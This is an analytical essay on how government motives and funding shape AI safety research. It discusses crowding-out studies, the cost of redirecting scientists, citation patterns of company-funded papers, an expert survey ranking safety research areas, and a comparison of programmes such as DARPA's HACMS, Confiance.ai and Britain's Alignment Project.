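The economists Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen studied displacement in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, first released in 2019. Displacement is hard to measure because governments do not choose industries at random. If they favour industries that are already growing, private and public spending will rise together even if neither causes the other. The economists therefore looked at changes in defence research spending, which often follow wars and international tension more than the prospects of a particular industry. They predicted each industry's gain from its usual share of that spending. If aerospace normally received 40 per cent of a country's defence research spending and the total rose by $1 billion, they would expect aerospace to get an extra $400 million, however well the industry was doing.

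Using data on industries in richer countries and on French firms, they found that public money attracted private money. When government funding for research in an industry rose by 10 per cent, companies' own research spending rose by about 4 to 6 per cent, depending on the version of the paper. At that rate, in an industry where the government spends $1 billion and firms spend $4 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would bring in roughly $160 million to $240 million from the firms. Companies also hired more researchers, so the increase was not just higher pay for the same people.

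The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cites the National Institutes of Health (NIH) as proof that public research can increase innovation without crowding out private investment, and wants a similar effort for AI assurance. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues estimated that each additional $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 more patents by private firms.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI safety research would follow the same pattern. Defence ministries often pay companies directly and later buy the product, so a firm that adds its own money can expect a customer, whereas NSF pays universities and does not buy the results. A drug company can patent a medicine based on public research, but an AI developer can rarely charge more because its model is slightly less likely to deceive people. Both studies also measured research or patents in general, so if public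 grants for interpretability led companies to spend more on making models capable, this would count as a success by their measures, even though the public might be less safe.

The supply of researchers is another difficulty. Austan Goolsbee found in 1998 that a good part of any increase in American research spending went into higher salaries, because it takes years to train more scientists. Few people are skilled at testing advanced AI, so a sudden $10 billion programme might mostly move the same specialists between employers. Grants that pay for doctoral students, as NSF's and Wallonia's do, add to the supply, but only after several years.

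Public money is least likely to displace private spending where companies were already doing little. Delaney and colleagues found hardly any company papers on harm from groups of interacting agents, so public money for that subject had little private work to replace. A developer is most likely to accept the government's help and spend its own money elsewhere when the research leads to improvements that customers notice, such as fewer invented facts.

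## Whether funders' motives change what researchers study

Public money may affect researchers' choice of subject as well as companies' budgets. The effect on researchers is hard to detect because funders choose people who already share their interests. If DARPA pays a mathematician who has worked on formal verification for ten years to do more of it, her topic matches the agency's motive, but she might have done the same work with another funder's money.

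A sudden change in a call for proposals gives better evidence, especially if some comparable researchers could not apply. Suppose a ministry opens a call on computer vision for railways in 2027. By 2030, the topic's share of papers has risen from 5 to 15 per cent in laboratories that could apply, and from 5 to 12 per cent in similar laboratories abroad. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the call accounts for only 3 of the 10 percentage points. Azoulay and Li, two economists who study research funding, recommend this kind of comparison between funded scientists or fields and similar unfunded ones.

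### What it costs to move a scientist

The best-known estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's direction comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of biomedical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) let most applicants propose their own subjects, but sometimes issue calls that set aside money, usually $2 million to $3 million, for a subject they consider neglected. Myers measured how closely the text of each call resembled each scientist's earlier work, then looked at who applied.

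Myers calculates the price by comparing how distance and money affect scientists' decisions to apply. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of scientists apply for a $2 million call close to their own subject, but only 5 per cent apply when the subject is more distant. If raising the distant call to $3 million brings applications back to 10 per cent, the extra $1 million compensates for the distance. Myers's model also accounts for the fact that a larger sum attracts more competitors, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning.

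Getting scientists to change what they study turned out to be expensive. A 2018 working paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that shifting a scientist's research by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", required four times the funding, or an extra $1 million a year. A later account, LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), estimated that a 30 per cent change would cost roughly $4 million, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grant types. The advocacy group ACSH illustrates a change of that size with a scientist who keeps the same animal and method but studies a different virus.

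A grant topic's similarity to scientists' past work affected applications far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applications as being at the 80th percentile. In the published version of the study, Myers found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeting.

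These prices may not apply to AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new animals, equipment and permits, while a machine-learning researcher can often run much the same code on new data. Funders might also attract AI researchers for less money by offering computing or access to an unreleased model instead of cash. But companies offer these researchers high salaries, so a ministry may have to pay more to interest them at all.

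If it costs anywhere near $4 million to move an established researcher far from their subject, most safety grants would be too small to do so. NSF's awards for safe learning systems averaged just under $1 million, and those of the British Alignment Project average about $600,000. Grants of this size would mainly attract people working on neighbouring problems. This might be enough for the Alignment Project, because a cryptographer can study debates between AI systems with much of the mathematics she already uses. Doctoral students should be cheaper to attract than professors, since they have no established subject to give up. The Belgian and French programmes that paid for doctorates may therefore have influenced the direction of research more than their budgets suggest.

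### Applicants who lost also changed direction

Myers measured only who applied. Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, followed what applicants to targeted calls in Sweden studied afterwards. The funder, the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, had a motive like those of many AI programmes. Its *Research Strategy 2021* (2021) gives the foundation's aim as strengthening Sweden's long-term competitiveness.

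Mancuso and Broström compared winners, rejected applicants, and similar researchers who had not applied. Applicants shifted their research towards the subject of the call more than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants shifted at about the same rate. The call may have changed people's plans, since a researcher who spends two months on a proposal may become interested in the subject, find collaborators, and then do the work with other money. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving in that direction, and the call gave them a reason to apply. Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have distinguished between these explanations.

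Either explanation is a problem for anyone who measures a programme's influence by the papers it funded. In *Does targeted research funding reshape research landscapes?*, RoRI, which studies research funding, reports similar doubts from Norway and Switzerland. Papers that acknowledged a targeted grant had a more distinctive subject than the same researchers' other papers. But the researchers' full publication records showed no clear evidence of larger or more sudden changes of subject than under grants with no set subject. A researcher can write the promised papers for the funder while the rest of the laboratory carries on as before. RoRI notes that its analysis covered only publications, so it would have missed other changes, such as a new contract with a railway company.

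None of these studies is about AI safety, but DARPA's AI Forge could provide a good test. Nearly 130 institutions described what they could contribute before receiving any money, and DARPA plans to revise the list of challenges every six months. An evaluator could check whether winners, rejected applicants and outsiders all change research topics after each revision. DARPA would have to keep the rejected proposals and let the evaluator study them.

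### Company money and influential papers

Companies might influence research without changing what researchers study if the papers they fund attract more attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, identifying funders from the acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022.

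| Funding acknowledged, 2018–22 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

The paper also reports that 12 per cent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. These percentages appear to be each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, which favours small groups. A group's h-index is the largest number *h* for which *h* of its papers have at least *h* citations each. For example, ten papers with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 citations have an h-index of 10, or 100 per cent of the papers. Ten copies of that group would contain 100 papers and have an h-index of 50, or 50 per cent, although the papers are no worse. Company-funded papers are still well ahead on the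 medians, which are a fairer comparison.

To measure insularity, Gnewuch and Ruas calculated what share of citations in company-funded papers went to other company-funded papers, and subtracted the average share across all three groups. The difference was 2 percentage points. The other two groups favoured their own kind of paper even more, although the paper's title presents the result as greater insularity among company-funded papers. Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work, 4.8 years old on average compared with 4.9 for papers with other outside funding, a gap of less than two months.

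The study cannot show that company money made papers influential. Companies can pick laboratories that already produce widely cited work, and they supply software and data that other researchers then cite. The link between funding and citations is also weaker than the paper suggests. The paper interprets a correlation of 0.133 as explaining 13.3 per cent of the variation in citations, but the usual measure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2 per cent. Acknowledgements also often leave out free computing or access to models, the support that AI companies can give most cheaply.

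The three groups of papers differed little in choice of subject. The ten fields that company-funded papers cited most received 77 per cent of those papers' citations, 75 per cent of citations from papers with other funding and 72 per cent of citations from papers with none. These fields are as broad as computer vision, so the figures would not reveal a change from studying bias to studying cyber attacks. Strauss and colleagues' count of individual topics is better evidence of such a change.

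### A small field that was already growing

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific publications, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2 per cent of all AI research. American authors contributed to more of them than authors from any other country. Most of the programmes for general-purpose models began after 2022, so this count is a baseline and cannot show what those programmes changed.

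Growth in a field can easily look like a funder's achievement even when it began before the funding. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched for papers published up to 2019 and found a marked increase in research from 2015, with interpretability contributing more than any other topic. DARPA's explainable AI programme started only in 2017, when companies were already putting neural networks into many products and had their own reasons to want explanations, so it may have sped up the growth but did not start it. The researchers found much less work on how to interrupt a system safely, or on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

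### What experts would do with $10 million

To judge whether a strategic motive diverts money from more useful work, a funder needs some idea of what is useful. *Expert Survey*, by Joe O'Brien of the think tank IAPS and seven colleagues (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025), divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. Only 53 did. About half of those who gave their background were academics, most of the rest worked in companies or non-profits, and one worked in government.

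Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to say how far they agreed with two statements:

- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
- **Tractability:** an additional $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The table shows a selection.

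| Rank | Area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception and related behaviour | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
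| 5 | Testing for cyber attack skills | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 7 | Measuring interactions between agents | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 44 | Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
| 54 | Formal verification | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11.80 | 11 |
| 65 | Robustness to small, deliberate changes in inputs | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 4 |

The exact ranks mean little. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had given it 3 instead of 5, its score would have dropped to 18.42 and its rank to sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so a high score may reflect enthusiastic specialists. The general preference for testing and monitoring is more reliable, because several of those areas had many raters who largely agreed.

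The military and security motives favour much of the research that ranked high. Governments worried about weapons and cyber attacks already pay their institutes to test models for both, and AI Forge covers groups of agents. An exporter of aircraft components has less use for these tests and more for formal verification and robustness, which ranked low. Reconciling different people's values ranked tenth, but it has no obvious industrial or military customer, so it depends more on funders interested in alignment for its own sake.

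DARPA and Confiance.ai may still have chosen well, even though formal verification ranked low. The proof for seL4 alone took 11 person-years, and Confiance.ai had €45 million over four years, so both had more time or money than the survey allowed for. That limit can matter a lot. Respondents considered access control very important, for example, but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger, coordinated programmes for such problems, which a defence ministry may be better able to afford than a charity.

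The 29 unranked areas include all those on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, as well as robots and vision systems. They are unranked because too few people rated them, so their absence doesn't mean they were judged unimportant. A ministry that chose what to fund from the ranking alone would overlook discrimination by hiring software and the pedestrian detectors that European carmakers study.

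### Five programmes compared

The table compares five programmes with different motives. Its last column lists subjects each programme excluded or gave low priority, though individual projects may be exceptions.

| Programme | Stated motive | Type of system | Methods funded | Absent or low priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACMS (DARPA) | Vehicles that a remote attacker cannot take over | Conventional software in aircraft | Formal verification, attacks by professional testers | Learned components, hardware faults, attacks needing physical access |
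| Confiance.ai (France) | Industrial leadership and certifiable products | Specialised learned systems in factories and vehicles | Data specification, robustness tests, uncertainty measurement, monitoring | General-purpose models, specifying human preferences |
| Alignment Project (Britain) | Keeping advanced AI under control, with adoption and growth | Highly capable general-purpose models | Theory and experiments from many disciplines | Bias, which the institute behind it has dropped |
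| CAISI since 2025 (United States) | National security and competition with China | American and foreign general-purpose models | Tests for cyber and weapons risks, hijacking of agents | Discrimination |
| CIFAR's safety programme (Canada) | Trust, as a condition for adoption | Mostly general-purpose models | Projects that researchers propose, on deepfakes, bias and interpretability | At first, far more intelligent AI as a threat to survival |

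The type of system explains researchers' choice of methods better than the funder's motive does. Confiance.ai could define an inspection system's working conditions because the system had one job, and a charity that cared only about workers' safety would probably have used the same method. CAISI and CIFAR's programme both deal mainly with general-purpose models, but their different motives led them to different problems. Motives may have their greatest effect at the start, when funders decide which systems to study and which people to protect from harm.

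### Four possible effects on research

#### More work on certifiable parts

Industrial funders want results that an engineer can apply to a component, such as a proven limit on its errors. Astrée is the clearest evidence that this preference changed research. Its developers might have worked on program analysis anyway, but without Airbus's code they would have had less reason to add an analysis for digital filters.

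MacKenzie's history of American computer security shows influence of the same limited kind, because the NSA affected which properties researchers proved more than the mathematics they used. The evidence of influence is weaker for Confiance.ai. Its companies chose the examples by proposing the use cases, but the CEA and DEEL had begun similar research before the programme existed.

An emphasis on components could leave the dangers of their interaction unstudied. Two agents may each pass every test and still cause harm together, for instance if a purchasing agent and a pricing agent respond to each other until prices reach absurd levels. The consortia did not set out to study such dangers, but there is no sign that they drew researchers away from the problem, as most of their engineers would otherwise have been building aircraft and cars.

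#### More work on security

Ministers in Britain and the United States moved their institutes towards crime, cyber attacks and weapons in 2025. The British institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which changed its work. Respondents to the expert survey, which ran from December 2024 to March 2025, also rated tests for such dangers highly, so the governments may have chosen this work both because it is important and because security is popular.

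The shift was also smaller than the new names suggest, because the British institute already focused on dangerous abilities and later funded alignment. A larger risk is that officials count money for defending people and computers as money for making AI safe. Such defence accounts for most of the main security items in Britain's October 2026 package.

#### Less work on bias and social harms

The best documented changes in instructions to researchers came in early 2025, when the British institute dropped bias as a topic and NIST removed discrimination from its consortium's research agreement. These decisions may have changed little research, because bias had been a small part of the British institute's work and NIST was not paying its consortium's members. No study appears to have compared what those members published before and after the change.

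Researchers can also turn to other funders. Canada was paying for work on dialect bias later that year, and the EU's TAILOR network, which openly aimed to improve competitiveness, covered fairness and privacy. Funders who want competitiveness can therefore still support research on social harms. European politicians hoped fairness would help sell products, while the American administration treated earlier work on discrimination as an obstacle to innovation. Access to models is harder to replace than money, because a university can find another grant to study bias but may have no other way to examine a model before release.

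#### Less open publication

Defence agencies have reason to keep results secret, and in the 1980s export controls prevented many developers from getting verification tools. But DARPA later published the HACMS quadcopter's code. Funders can also have a commercial reason to publish. Confiance.ai released many of its tools because its partners wanted the method to become a global standard.

Researchers also keep work secret without a strategic funder. Juric and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with extreme risks, decided not to publish most of its work for security reasons. They suggest that such decisions could partly explain why they found so few papers on some long-term problems. Comparing funders by their publications therefore makes the programmes that publish least look least active. Such a comparison would have missed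 CAISI's tests of OpenAI's agent, because the public learned of the flaw from the company.

### Money that appeals to safety might not have won

Supporters of strategic arguments can accept that funders' motives influence the choice of topics and still think the arguments are worth making. Suppose that an appeal to public safety would raise £30 million, all of it for alignment, while an appeal to growth and independence would raise £120 million. If a third of the larger sum goes to alignment, researchers in that field get £40 million, which is £10 million more than the safety appeal would have raised. If less than a quarter goes to alignment, they get less than they would have from the safety appeal.

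The British institute's history supports this view, because the institute grew out of a £100 million taskforce that ministers had first justified on grounds of national capability. LawZero is another example, since ministers who cited sovereignty and jobs are paying for long-term research that companies have little reason to do. By comparison, NSF justified its programme on grounds of user protection, and its first awards totalled only $10.9 million.

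Opponents of strategic arguments for safety funding can point out that much strategic money goes elsewhere. Canada has promised Cohere more than ten times as much as LawZero, and Britain's Sovereign AI unit was to receive more than twice the sum planned for the AI Security Institute. Researchers who rely on strategic arguments may also lose support when the strategy changes, as Europe's did when the Commission turned towards gigafactories. Appeals to protection can also succeed. Britain gave its institute another £120 million in 2026 after a run of security incidents, although the Treasury also cited investment and independence.

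Nobody can observe how much the British or Canadian parliament would have spent if ministers had talked only about safety. The totals for Cohere and Sovereign AI don't show this either, because governments might have bought computing and shares in AI companies even if safety researchers had never made a strategic argument. Safety researchers' funding should be compared with what they would have received without that argument, which for LawZero might have been much less.
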